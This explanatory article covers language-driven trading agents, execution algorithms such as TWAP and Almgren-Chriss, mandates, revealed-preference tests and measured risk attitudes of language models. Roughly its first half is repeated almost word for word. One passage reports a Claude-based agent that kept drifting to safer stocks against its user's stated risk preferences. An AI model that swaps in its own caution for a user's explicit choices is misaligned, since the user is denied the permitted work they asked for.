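# Predicting and auditing trading agents that follow natural-language instructions

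## What are language-driven trading agents, and how do they differ from earlier trading algorithms?

Algorithmic trading is the use of computer programs to choose and place orders in financial markets. Until recently, a programmer had to specify in code or a mathematical formula what such a program should do. A language-driven agent is a newer kind of trading system in which a large language model (LLM), the type of AI model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses orders based on instructions in ordinary language. For example, Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, set up one agent with just two sentences, beginning "You are a value investor who focuses on fundamental analysis."

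*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, dates the first such agents to about 2022. Of the 185 studies it collected, 80 described a system that issued orders or portfolio weights and tested them in a backtest (a trial on past market data), a simulation or a live market. Some agents now handle real money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), a report by the laboratory that built the agents it describes, covers 3,505 accounts that users funded with their own cryptocurrency. For 21 days in February and March 2026, agents that all ran on the language model Qwen3-235B traded those accounts in a market of 12 memecoins (cryptocurrencies that start as jokes).

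Before an agent trades, a client, auditor or regulator will want to know roughly what it will do, and afterwards they will want to check what it did. Both tasks were easier with older trading programs. We need a few market terms to explain why.

### Orders, prices and positions

An exchange keeps a list of standing offers to buy and to sell each share, which traders call the order book. This one comes from Lopez-Lira's simulated stock market, at a moment when one of his agents had to make a decision:

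| Offers to buy | Offers to sell |
|---|---|
| 1,900 shares at $28.00 | 4,400 shares at $29.00 |
| 1,500 shares at $27.50 | 1,000 shares at $29.50 |
| 2,500 shares at $27.00 | 2,000 shares at $30.00 |
| | 3,800 shares at $50.40 |
| | 2,000 shares at $57.00 |

The highest offer to buy ($28) is the best bid, and the lowest offer to sell ($29) is the best ask. A **market order** trades immediately at the best prices available in the order book. On an ordinary exchange, a market order to sell 2,500 shares here would sell 1,900 at $28 and the other 600 at $27.50, for an average of $27.88. It would also lower the best bid to $27.50, an effect called price impact, which is why traders with many shares to sell usually avoid selling them all at once.

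A **limit order** sets the worst price the trader will accept. If nobody will trade at that price yet, the order waits in the order book and may never trade. Orders at better prices trade first, and among orders at the same price, the earliest trades first.

A trader's **position** is what the trader holds, such as 10,000 shares. **Fundamental value** is what a share is worth based on the income it will bring, regardless of its current price. In the version of Lopez-Lira's market that has no end date, this is the expected dividend divided by the interest rate. **Drawdown** is the fall in an account from its highest point so far. For example, an account that climbs to $1.2 million and then drops to $900,000 has a drawdown of 25%. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a benchmark for language-driven agents on stock markets, includes maximum drawdown among its measures because total return doesn't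 show how far an account fell along the way.

### One order, three kinds of system

Suppose a fund wants to sell 100,000 shares by the close of trading today.

A **rule-based algorithm** is a program whose coded conditions determine each order. The simplest rule for this job divides the day into equal periods and sells the same number of shares in each. With five periods, that means 20,000 shares per period. Traders call this TWAP, after the time-weighted average price it aims for. Anyone who has the code can work out the size and timing of every sale before the market opens, though not the prices. A more elaborate rule might sell faster when the price falls, so its schedule depends on that day's prices. An outsider with the code can still run it on made-up market data for a day and see what it would order. The same data always produce the same orders, unless the programmer built in some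 randomness.

Other traders can exploit an agent this predictable. *When AI Trading Agents Compete* (2025) describes a simulated TWAP agent that trades 1,200 units over 1,200 seconds, averaging 50 units in each 50-second window, and whose "simplicity makes for predictable behaviour". The paper then sets it against a market maker, a trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell, which has learned its strategy by trial and error.

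An **objective-driven algorithm** chooses orders to maximise or minimise a stated mathematical quantity. The classic case is Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*. They define the cost of a sale as the value of the shares at the starting price minus the money the seller actually receives. Selling fast makes this cost larger on average, because of price impact. Selling slowly makes it more uncertain, because the price can wander while the seller still holds shares. Write *E* for the expected cost and *V* for its variance (a measure of how widely the cost might scatter). The program then picks the schedule that minimises

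*E* + λ*V*

where λ (lambda) is how many dollars of expected cost the seller will pay to get rid of one unit of variance. If price impact grows in proportion to the speed of selling, the answer is a formula. With *X* shares to sell by time *T*, the number still unsold at time *t* is

*X* · sinh(κ(*T* − *t*)) / sinh(κ*T*)

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, and κ is close to the square root of λσ²/η when the trading periods are short. Here σ is the volatility of the price and η the strength of the temporary price impact. A larger λ gives a larger κ, and a larger κ means more selling early on.

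Almgren and Chriss supply parameters for a test stock: a price of $50, volatility of 30% a year and daily volume of 5 million shares. Our order, on that stock, with the day cut into five periods, comes out like this:

| λ | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 | Expected cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | $32,250 | $46,500 |
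| 0.000001 | 21,700 | 20,550 | 19,710 | 19,160 | 18,880 | $32,300 | $45,100 |
| 0.00001 | 33,370 | 23,660 | 17,390 | 13,660 | 11,920 | $36,000 | $35,800 |

When λ is zero, the seller doesn't mind risk, and the formula gives the equal slices of the TWAP rule. The middle row uses the value from Almgren and Chriss's example. A seller ten times as averse to risk sells a third of the shares in the first period. Compared with equal slices, this costs nearly $3,800 more on average but cuts the standard deviation by almost a quarter.

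So an outsider who knows λ and the estimates of volatility and impact can again write out the schedule in advance. Almgren and Chriss prove that if the program recalculates at midday, the best plan for the remaining shares is the rest of the original plan. This assumes that past price moves carry no information about later ones. If a scheduled announcement might change the volatility, the program follows one schedule until the news and picks another once the outcome is known. Even without λ, an outsider who knows the form of the model, the deadline and the length of a period can work out κ from the ratio of the first two sales, then use κ to calculate the remaining sales and the size of the whole order.

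Some objective-driven algorithms are less transparent. They learn a trading policy from data to score well on a reward the developer has specified, and there is no formula to solve by hand. But the reward is still written down, so an outsider can at least measure how well the program scores on it.

A trader could give the same job to a language-driven agent by telling it, "Sell 100,000 shares by the close without moving the price too much." This standing instruction is the agent's **mandate**. If the agent complies, the mandate fixes the direction, total and deadline of the trade, but not the schedule. It leaves the agent to decide how much price movement is too much, whether a move counts if it reverses within ten minutes, and how much risk of a falling market to accept in order to limit its own effect on the price. The agent could reasonably sell 20,000 shares in each period, sell 40,000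 in the first few minutes because the order book looks deep, or hold back most of the order for the busy half-hour before the close.

A human broker might phone the client to clarify an incomplete instruction, and language models can sometimes ask too. *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (2026), another survey, describes work by Kang and colleagues on how models interpret incomplete trading instructions and request the missing details. If the agent doesn't ask, the model fills the gap itself, and no one can look up its choice as they could look up λ in a settings file. In slides for a November 2025 talk, Lopez-Lira describes the difference from classic algorithmic trading as "No clear rules or objective function."

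Before the first trade, an outsider who has only the mandate can work out a set of acceptable schedules, but that set is large. To narrow it down, they have to run the agent on invented or historical markets and observe what it does. They have to do this more than once, because the same model can give different answers to the same inputs.

A developer can also design an agent to limit the orders it can place. *Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to split a large order, called a parent order, into small ones. The model gives only a score between −1 and 1, which ordinary software converts into an order between half and one and a half times the size it would have if the parent order were split equally. An outsider can't predict the exact size of each order but can rule out sizes outside that range.

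Shen and colleagues tested the system on Shenzhen Stock Exchange data from April 2026, running each order eight times to average out variation in the model's answers. Using orders that traded immediately, the version built on DeepSeek-v4-flash beat equal slices by 1.02 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 2.12. The GPT-5.4 version gained 0.52 basis points and the Almgren-Chriss schedule gained 0.35, but I wouldn't rely on this ranking.

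## What are language-driven trading agents, and how do they differ from earlier trading algorithms?

Algorithmic trading is the use of computer programs to choose and place orders in financial markets. Until recently, a programmer had to specify what such a program should do in code or a mathematical formula. A *language-driven agent* is a newer kind of trading system in which a large language model (LLM), the type of AI model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses orders based on instructions in ordinary language. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) set up one agent with just two sentences, beginning "You are a value investor who focuses on fundamental analysis."

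*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, dates the first such agents to about 2022. Of the 185 studies it collected, 80 described a system that issued orders or portfolio weights and tested them in a backtest (on past market data), a simulation or a live market. Some agents now handle real money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), a report by the laboratory that built the agents, covers 3,505 accounts that users funded with their own cryptocurrency. For 21 days in February and March 2026, agents all running on the language model Qwen3-235B traded those accounts in a market of 12 memecoins (cryptocurrencies mostly based on internet jokes).

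Before an agent trades, a client, auditor or regulator will want to know roughly what it will do, and afterwards they will want to check what it did. Both tasks were easier with older trading programs.

### Orders, prices and positions

An exchange keeps a list of standing offers to buy and to sell each share, which traders call the order book. This one comes from Lopez-Lira's simulated stock market, at a moment when one of his agents had to make a decision:

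| Offers to buy | Offers to sell |
|---|---|
| 1,900 shares at $28.00 | 4,400 shares at $29.00 |
| 1,500 shares at $27.50 | 1,000 shares at $29.50 |
| 2,500 shares at $27.00 | 2,000 shares at $30.00 |
| | 3,800 shares at $50.40 |
| | 2,000 shares at $57.00 |

The highest offer to buy ($28) is the best bid, and the lowest offer to sell ($29) is the best ask. A *market order* trades immediately at whatever prices the book holds. On an ordinary exchange, a market order to sell 2,500 shares here would fill the bids for 1,900 shares at $28 and sell the other 600 at $27.50, for an average of $27.88. It would also lower the best bid to $27.50, an effect called price impact. Traders avoid selling a large number of shares all at once because of this effect.

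A *limit order* sets the worst price the trader will accept, and waits in the order book if nobody will trade at that price yet. Orders at better prices trade first, and among orders at the same price, the earliest trades first. The trader won't get a worse price than the limit, but the order may never trade.

A trader's *position* is what the trader holds, say 10,000 shares. *Fundamental value* is what a share is worth based on the income it will bring, regardless of its current price. In the version of Lopez-Lira's market with no end date, this is the expected dividend divided by the interest rate. *Drawdown* is the fall in an account's value from its highest point so far. For example, an account that climbs to $1.2 million and then drops to $900,000 has a drawdown of 25%. Total return alone doesn't show how large these falls were. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a benchmark for language-driven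 agents on stock markets, includes the maximum drawdown among its measures.

### One order, three kinds of system

Suppose a fund wants to sell 100,000 shares by the close of trading today.

A *rule-based algorithm* is a program whose coded conditions determine each order. The simplest rule for this job divides the day into equal periods and sells the same amount in each, so with five periods it sells 20,000 shares at a time. Traders call this TWAP, after the time-weighted average price it aims for. Anyone who has the code can work out the size and timing of every sale before the market opens, though not the prices. A more elaborate rule might sell faster when the price falls, which makes the schedule depend on what happens that day. An outsider with the code can still run it on hypothetical market data to see what it would order, and the same data always produces the same orders unless the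 programmer built in some randomness.

Other traders can take advantage of an algorithm this predictable. *When AI Trading Agents Compete* (2025) describes a simulated TWAP agent whose "simplicity makes for predictable behaviour". It trades 1,200 units over 1,200 seconds in 50-second windows, an average of 50 units per window. The paper sets this agent against a market maker, a trader that continually offers both to buy and to sell, which learned its strategy by trial and error.

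An *objective-driven algorithm* chooses orders to maximise or minimise a stated mathematical quantity. The classic case is Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*. They define the cost of a sale as the value of the shares at the starting price minus the money the seller actually receives. Selling fast makes this cost larger on average, because of price impact. Selling slowly makes it more uncertain, because the price can wander while the seller still holds shares. Write *E* for the expected cost and *V* for its variance (a measure of how widely the cost might scatter). The program then picks the schedule that minimises

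*E* + λ*V*

where λ (lambda) is how many dollars of expected cost the seller will pay to get rid of one unit of variance. If price impact grows in proportion to the speed of selling, the answer is a formula. With *X* shares to sell by time *T*, the number still unsold at time *t* is

*X* · sinh(κ(*T* − *t*)) / sinh(κ*T*)

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, and κ is close to the square root of λσ²/η when the trading periods are short. Here σ is the volatility of the price and η the strength of the temporary price impact. A larger λ gives a larger κ, and a larger κ means more selling early on.

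Almgren and Chriss supply parameters for a test stock: a price of $50, volatility of 30% a year and daily volume of 5 million shares. For the 100,000-share order on that stock, with the day cut into five periods, the formula gives these sales:

| λ | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 | Expected cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | $32,250 | $46,500 |
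| 0.000001 | 21,700 | 20,550 | 19,710 | 19,160 | 18,880 | $32,300 | $45,100 |
| 0.00001 | 33,370 | 23,660 | 17,390 | 13,660 | 11,920 | $36,000 | $35,800 |

When λ is zero, the seller is indifferent to risk, and the formula produces the same equal slices as the TWAP rule. The middle row uses the value of λ from Almgren and Chriss's example. A seller ten times as averse to risk sells a third of the shares in the first period. Compared with selling in equal slices, this costs nearly $3,800 more on average but cuts the standard deviation by almost a quarter.

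So an outsider who knows λ and the estimates of volatility and impact can again write out the schedule in advance. Almgren and Chriss prove that recalculating the best plan for the remaining shares at midday gives the rest of the original plan. This result assumes that past price moves carry no information about later ones. If a scheduled announcement might change the volatility, the program follows one schedule until the news and picks another once the outcome is known. The outsider can also predict the sales without knowing λ. If they know the form of the model, the deadline and the length of a period, they can calculate κ from the ratio of the first two sales, then use κ and those sales to calculate all the remaining sales and the size of the whole order.

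Some objective-driven algorithms are less transparent. They learn a trading policy from data to score well on a reward the developer specified, and there is no formula to solve by hand. But the reward is still written down, so an outsider can at least measure how well the program scores on it.

A language-driven agent might be told, "Sell 100,000 shares by the close without moving the price too much." This standing instruction is the agent's *mandate*. If the agent complies, the mandate determines the direction, total and deadline, but leaves the schedule open. It doesn't specify how much price movement is too much, whether a move counts if it reverses within ten minutes, or how much risk of a falling market the agent should accept in exchange for moving the price less. The agent could reasonably sell 20,000 shares in each of five periods, sell 40,000 in the first few minutes because the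 order book looks deep, or hold back most of the order for a busy half-hour before the close.

A human broker given an incomplete instruction might phone the client and ask. Language models can sometimes ask too. *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (2026), another survey, describes work by Kang and colleagues on how models interpret incomplete trading instructions and request the missing details. If the agent doesn't ask, the model fills the gap itself, and there is no λ in a settings file for anyone to look up. In slides for a November 2025 talk, Lopez-Lira wrote that, unlike classic algorithmic trading, this kind of trading has "No clear rules or objective function."

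Before the first trade, an outsider who has only the mandate can work out which schedules would be acceptable, but there are many of them. To narrow them down, the outsider has to run the agent on invented or historical markets. They have to do this more than once because the same model can give different answers to the same inputs.

A developer can also design an agent to limit the orders it can place. In *Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had language models help execute parent orders, which are large orders that a trader splits into small ones. When a small order is due, the model gives a score between −1 and 1, and ordinary software converts the score into an order between half and one and a half times the size it would be if the parent order were split equally. An outsider can't predict the exact size of each order but can rule out sizes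 outside that range.

Shen and colleagues tested the system on Shenzhen Stock Exchange data from April 2026, running each order eight times to average out variation in the model's answers. With orders that traded immediately, the version built on DeepSeek-v4-flash beat equal slices by 1.02 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 2.12. The version built on GPT-5.4 beat them by 0.52, and the Almgren-Chriss schedule by 0.35. This ranking calls for considerable caution because the simulated exchange completely fills any order that reaches the quoted price, whatever its size, and the price then moves as it did in the historical data. The test therefore leaves out price impact, which is the cost that Almgren and Chriss's formula is designed to control and the only thing that "without moving the price too much" refers to.

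### The parts of a language-driven agent

Xia and colleagues divide an agent into perception, memory, reasoning and execution. Lopez-Lira published the full text that one agent in his simulation receives, which shows what these parts look like in practice.

The mandate usually sits in the system prompt, the text that the model receives before everything else. Mandates differ a lot in how much they specify. Lopez-Lira's speculator gets a single sentence: "You are a speculator who tries to profit from market inefficiencies." His market maker gets a long list of guidelines, which include placing buy orders 1–3% below the current price and sell orders 1–3% above it, and never placing a sell order more than 10% above the buy orders. In a commercial product, the user may write only part of the mandate. The agents in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* act on strategy text and slider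 settings from the user and on prompt templates from the company.

Each round, the software adds a new report on the market. The speculator's report covers the last price and volume, the order book, its own holdings, cash and standing orders, recent prices, the dividend and the interest rate. The designer's choice of what to include matters. Lopez-Lira, for example, withheld any estimate of fundamental value from the speculator to see what it would infer on its own.

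A language model doesn't remember anything between calls, so the software has to store whatever the agent needs to remember and give it to the model again. The speculator's software supplies a short table of past prices. More elaborate agents keep a searchable record of earlier decisions and their results. Many also have tools, which are functions the model can call, for instance to look up a price. The laboratory behind the memecoin accounts gave its later agents ten tools. Most of these agents traded simulated accounts of $10,000 at live prices. Tools make an agent's decisions harder to reconstruct afterwards, because the information it saw depends on what it looked up.

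An exchange can't execute an order written in prose, so the model has to answer in a fixed format, called *structured output*. Lopez-Lira's format requires a direction (buy or sell), a whole number of shares, an order type and, for a limit order, a price. It also has fields for the agent's estimate of fundamental value, its prediction of the next price and a short explanation.

The *executor* is the ordinary software that receives the model's proposed orders, checks them and sends them to the market. In *From Knowing to Doing*, it rejects orders that are in the wrong format, break position limits or involve shares outside the permitted list, then logs the rejection and continues. Lopez-Lira's software checks that a buyer has the cash and a seller has the shares. It can also shrink an order that the agent can't afford, so the executed order may differ from the one the model proposed.

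A *hard limit* is a limit on positions, losses or orders that the executor enforces whatever the model proposes. An instruction in the mandate is a hard limit only if the executor also enforces it. Lopez-Lira's prompts tell the agents not to sell shares they don't own, and the software checks this too, so the rule holds. The market maker's 10% rule is also in the prompt, but the software checks he describes cover cash, shares and format. Judging by that description, the 10% rule seems to hold only when the model follows it.

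### The speculator's order

The order book at the start of this section is the one the speculator faced in round 4 of a simulation. The episode shows how every part of an agent is used in one decision. The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so the episode doesn't show how well today's models trade.

The agent held 10,000 shares and $988,500 in cash, and had a standing order to buy 400 shares at $28. The last price was $29. The next dividend would be $2.40 or $0.40 with equal probability, so $1.40 on average, and the interest rate was 5%. The model divided the average dividend by the interest rate and got $28 per share. It concluded that the share was slightly overpriced, and predicted that the price would stay at about $29 in the next round. Then it offered 1,000 shares for sale with a limit of $29.50.

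If the agent's prediction is right, this order won't trade. The order book held 4,400 shares for sale at $29.00 and another 1,000 at $29.50 that had arrived earlier. Buyers would have to take all 5,400 before reaching the agent's shares, and the last trading volume in the agent's market report was 500. The model's stated reason for the order was to "capitalize on potential price increases", which is hard to reconcile with its forecast of no increase.

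The sell order at $29.50 can be read as sensible speculation. Trading was free in this market, and if the price did jump, the agent would sell at $1.50 above its estimate of value. It also left its buy order at $28 in place, so it stood ready to buy at $28 and sell at $29.50. But an offer at $29.00 would have earned $1 a share over the estimated value with a better chance of finding a buyer, and the mandate gives no reason to prefer either price. Nor does it explain why the agent offered 1,000 shares and not 100 or 10,000. An outsider with the mandate and the market report might have guessed that the agent would sell, but would have had no basis for predicting the price or quantity.

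The order also passed the executor's checks, because the direction was valid, the quantity was a whole number and the agent owned the shares. The format recorded both the predicted price and the limit price, so a program could have flagged the mismatch, but only if someone had thought to write that check.

### Models that advise and models that write code

Many trading systems use a language model without letting it choose orders. Some use it only to produce signals. In an example from Lopez-Lira's slides, the model receives a headline reporting that Cigna has called off its pursuit of the insurer Humana, and has to judge whether the news is good or bad for Humana's share price in the short term. It returns "NO", with a sentence of explanation. Software can then turn thousands of such answers into a portfolio by a fixed rule. Fu (2025), in *The New Quant*, a survey of language models in finance,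 recommends producing signals separately from deciding how much money to put behind them. The model can still misjudge a headline, but anyone with its answers and the rule can work out the trades.

*FinEvo* (2026), a simulation of competing trading strategies, includes a design that falls in between. A language model takes market indicators and news as input and outputs buy, sell or hold. If the output is buy or sell, the software places a market order for a fixed quantity. This is a language-driven agent because the model's output determines whether to trade and in which direction, but the fixed quantity means the most it can trade in a round is known in advance.

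Other systems use the model to write code. AlphaAgent, one of the examples in Xia and colleagues' survey, uses a model to propose and refine factors, which are formulas that score shares by their expected return, and to express them in code. Once the code is finished and the model no longer takes part, a rule-based algorithm does the trading, and an outsider can read and run it like any other. However, Xia and colleagues also describe agents that change their own strategy code as they go along, and an outsider's reading of that code is accurate only until the next revision.

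## What does an agent pursue when no objective is written down?

Almgren and Chriss's formula gives a schedule and also lets anyone calculate, in dollars and by the client's own standard, how much worse a different schedule is. For example, if a bug makes the program of their most risk-averse seller from the earlier example (λ = 0.00001) sell in five equal slices, *E* + λ*V* comes out about $5,100 higher than it should.

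Suppose a language-driven agent is told to sell the same shares "without moving the price too much", and it also sells in equal slices. The mandate allows many schedules and doesn't rank them, so two competent auditors could disagree about whether selling in equal slices was an error, let alone what it cost.

Profit is a poor substitute for the missing measure. It depends partly on luck and doesn't reflect how much risk the agent took to earn it. It also doesn't show whether the agent followed its instructions, since Lopez-Lira found that his agents kept following theirs even when this lost money.

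### A probability for every order

Economists usually describe a rational trader as someone who maximises expected utility. A utility function *U* assigns a value to each level of wealth *W*, and the trader picks the order *o* that makes the average of *U*(*W*) as high as possible, given the market state *s*:

*o*\* = arg max E[*U*(*W*) | *o*, *s*]

The shape of *U* describes the trader's attitude to risk. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the trader will turn down some gambles that would make money on average. The best order can be calculated from *U* and the probabilities of the possible outcomes.

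A language-driven agent has no *U* to start from. What it has is a probability for each order it might propose:

P(*o* | *m*, *s*, *h*, θ)

Here *m* is the mandate, *h* is the history (past trades and anything else the software supplies from memory) and θ is the model. The same agent in the same market might propose selling 1,000 shares in seven runs out of ten, holding in two and buying in one. The expression includes the client's wishes only through the text of *m*, and changing *s*, *h* or θ can alter the result even if *m* stays the same.

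These probabilities come from how a language model writes. It produces text in small units called tokens, and it gives every possible next token a score, or logit. If *u*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, the software picks that token with probability

P(*i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/τ)

where τ is a setting called temperature. Suppose the only possible answers are "buy" and "sell". At a temperature of 1, if "buy" scores 2 points higher, the model picks it 88% of the time. If the gap is 1 point, this drops to 73%. As the temperature approaches zero, the higher score wins every time.

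Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this formula is identical to a standard economic model of human choice, in which a person picks the option with the highest sum of utility and random noise. The scores can be treated as utilities for any model and any prompt, so doing this does not show that the model had an objective all along. Within one prompt, the scores always rank the options consistently because they are numbers, but they only amount to an objective if they stay consistent from one prompt to the next.

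### How the model fills the gaps

A trading agent's mandate might read, "You are a value investor. Buy undervalued companies, protect the client's capital and stay fully invested." This specifies a style but no loss limit, time horizon or order of priority among the instructions.

Suppose the agent bought 10,000 shares at $24, having estimated their value at $28. The price then falls to $18, while the estimate stays the same. The shares are now a better bargain, so a value investor might buy more. But the client has lost 25% on the position, and protecting capital could mean selling. A 20% loss limit would require the agent to sell, and a five-year horizon would make waiting easier to defend. Since the mandate has neither, the model's training and the rest of the prompt determine what the agent does.

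The same goes for the size of an order. A trader who expects a share to gain $2, with a standard deviation of $10, might score a purchase of *q* shares as expected gain minus λ times variance. The score is then 2*q* − 100λ*q*², which is highest when *q* = 0.01/λ. A value investor with λ at 0.000001 buys 10,000 shares, and another value investor who is ten times as averse to risk buys 1,000.

Models seem to have default preferences in trading decisions. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026) describes Jake Nesler, a software engineer who built a trading agent on Anthropic's model Claude and ran it with $100,000 of simulated money. He spent two and a half weeks teaching it how he thought about risk, when to enter a trade and how much to buy, but it kept drifting towards large, stable companies. He had to override it repeatedly to get the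 riskier trades he wanted. By his own figures, the adjusted agent made about 7% in 30 days, against roughly 4.5% for the S&P 500, with drawdowns of up to 22%.

The article attributes the caution to the financial advice in the model's training data. That's plausible, but one trader's experience can't confirm it. Nesler noticed the default only because it clashed with what he wanted. A client with no firm view about how much risk to take might never have realised that the model had chosen for them.

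### Can an agent's choices reveal an objective?

If nobody wrote down an objective, an outsider may be able to recover one from the agent's trades. Economists have long done this with shoppers' purchases, using a method called *revealed preference*. It starts by checking whether the choices contradict each other.

Imagine two tickets. One pays $10 if a share rises tomorrow, and the other pays $10 if it doesn't. An agent has $100 to spend, and a tester asks it to choose twice, with the same information about the share but different prices:

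| | Price of "rise" ticket | Price of "no rise" ticket | Agent buys | Cost of the other trial's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | $4 | $6 | 4 "rise", 14 "no rise" | $80 |
| Trial 2 | $6 | $4 | 14 "rise", 4 "no rise" | $80 |

In trial 1, the agent could have bought the trial 2 bundle and kept $20. It spent the full $100 on the trial 1 bundle instead, which revealed a preference for that bundle. Its choice in trial 2 revealed the opposite preference. No fixed utility function that values extra tickets can produce both choices.

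The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference* (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including ones that involve a longer chain of choices. If choices show bundle A to be at least as good as bundle B, directly or through a chain, then on the day the agent chose B, A must have cost at least as much as the agent spent. Andrews (2026) proposes using this test on language models in *Revealed Rationality*, because a tester can generate as many choice problems as needed and doesn't have to know the right answers. The test is based on Afriat's theorem, which states that a set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function could have produced it.

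The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) is a common measure of how close an agent's choices are to being consistent. It is the fraction of each budget that remains after the budgets used in the comparisons are shrunk just enough to remove the contradictions. A perfectly consistent agent scores 1, and the agent in the table scores 0.8.

The first well-known result comes from *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), in which Chen, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in problems about risk, time, sharing and food. The model's average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four, higher than that of the human subjects. However, as Andrews notes, the problems had only two goods each and relatively few budgets, which left limited room for contradictions. He also cites Wen (2025), who found that giving a model a persona such as "economist" substantially reduced its compliance with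 GARP. Since many mandates begin with a persona, a tester should run the check with the real mandate in place.

Real trades are weaker evidence than a controlled test because the agent's information can change between trades. If the agent in the table had read bad news between the two trials, its choices might make sense. A more basic difficulty, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), is that the theory assumes a single agent choosing from explicit budgets, while tests of language models often have to treat the prompt as the budget.

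Even a perfect score doesn't identify the objective. Afriat's theorem guarantees that at least one utility function fits, but usually many do. Suppose an outsider sees an agent buy 10,000 shares and assumes it scores purchases like the trader with the $2 expected gain. The purchase fits an expected gain of $2 with λ at 0.000001 and an expected gain of 20 cents with λ at 0.0000001 equally well, so the outsider can't tell a cautious agent with a high forecast from a bold one with a low forecast. Asking the agent for its forecast may not resolve the ambiguity. Andrews cites Yamin and colleagues (2026), who found that the probabilities language models stated didn't fully explain their decisions.

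*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the corresponding method in computer science. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a program to score well on a stated reward, while the inverse method starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that many rewards fit any given behaviour. The simplest is a reward of zero for everything, which makes every action optimal. To choose among the candidates, they favoured rewards under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

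Ng and Russell assumed that the agent acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, dropped that assumption. An observer must then infer both a reward and a *planner*, meaning the way the agent turns the reward into actions. Suppose an agent buys 1,000 shares whenever the price rises by 2%. It could be maximising profit on the forecast that rises continue, imitating a momentum trader whatever the profit, or trying to lose money but choosing its trades badly. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that absurd combinations of planner and reward can be about as simple as the sensible ones, so preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. The observer has to bring in outside assumptions about what the agent is doing.

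It is usually safe to assume that a human trader wants to make money, but a language-driven agent may have a different aim. Imitation is a serious possibility, since Lopez-Lira concluded that his agents aimed to follow instructions rather than maximise profit. He used models from 2024, so his conclusion may not hold for newer ones.

### Measured attitudes to risk

Researchers can still get a single number out of a model's choices if they assume the shape of the utility function in advance. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between portfolios described only by expected return μ and standard deviation σ. They assumed that each portfolio is worth

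*V* = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where β measures risk aversion. One of their sample questions offers a return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, or 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. Under this formula, a chooser takes the safer portfolio if β is above about 1.67. A single answer therefore only shows which side of 1.67 the model is on, and it takes many questions with different numbers to estimate β.

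Every model in the study, all available in June 2026, was risk-averse, though the degree varied between companies. The models almost always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and their rankings were consistent across separate questions. But irrelevant details could also affect their preferences. Moving an option in the list could change its score, and adding a clearly inferior third portfolio could change how strongly a model preferred one of the other two. These shifts rarely reversed a ranking unless the options were nearly tied. But when software samples the model's answers, the strength of a preference determines how often each option is picked, as in the drop from 88% to 73% described earlier.

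Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) used simpler gambles in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. In their basic test, the model chooses between a coin flip for 20 game tokens or nothing and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They asked each question 50 times and estimated the sure amount at which the model is indifferent, called the *certainty equivalent*. The coin flip is worth 10 tokens on average, and a lower certainty equivalent means more risk aversion.

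The certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The researchers count 9.49 as risk-neutral, since the sure amounts went up in whole tokens and a model that switches to the sure option at exactly 10 scores about 9.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 gave nearly the same answers however the researchers worded the question. Claude Opus 5 was less stable, and its certainty equivalent moved by 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time.

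The test format may partly explain why Buchanan and Foster found risk aversion everywhere while some of these models look neutral. Buchanan and Foster tested models without extended reasoning and made them answer in a single token. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models calculate the average payoffs and pick the larger one. In support of this, older models came closer to neutral when they could write out their reasoning or see all the options together. Trading decisions rarely allow such a clean calculation, so a neutral score on coin flips is weak evidence that an agent will be neutral in a market.

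The neutrality also faded as the amounts grew. In a second test, the researchers offered a coin flip between half and one and a half times some average payoff, and raised that average from $10 to $10 million. The money was hypothetical throughout. The table shows how far below the average payoff each model's certainty equivalent fell:

| Model | At $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
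| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |

Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk-neutral at every stake size, but Claude Sonnet 5 would accept a sure $7.6 million instead of a coin flip between $5 million and $15 million.

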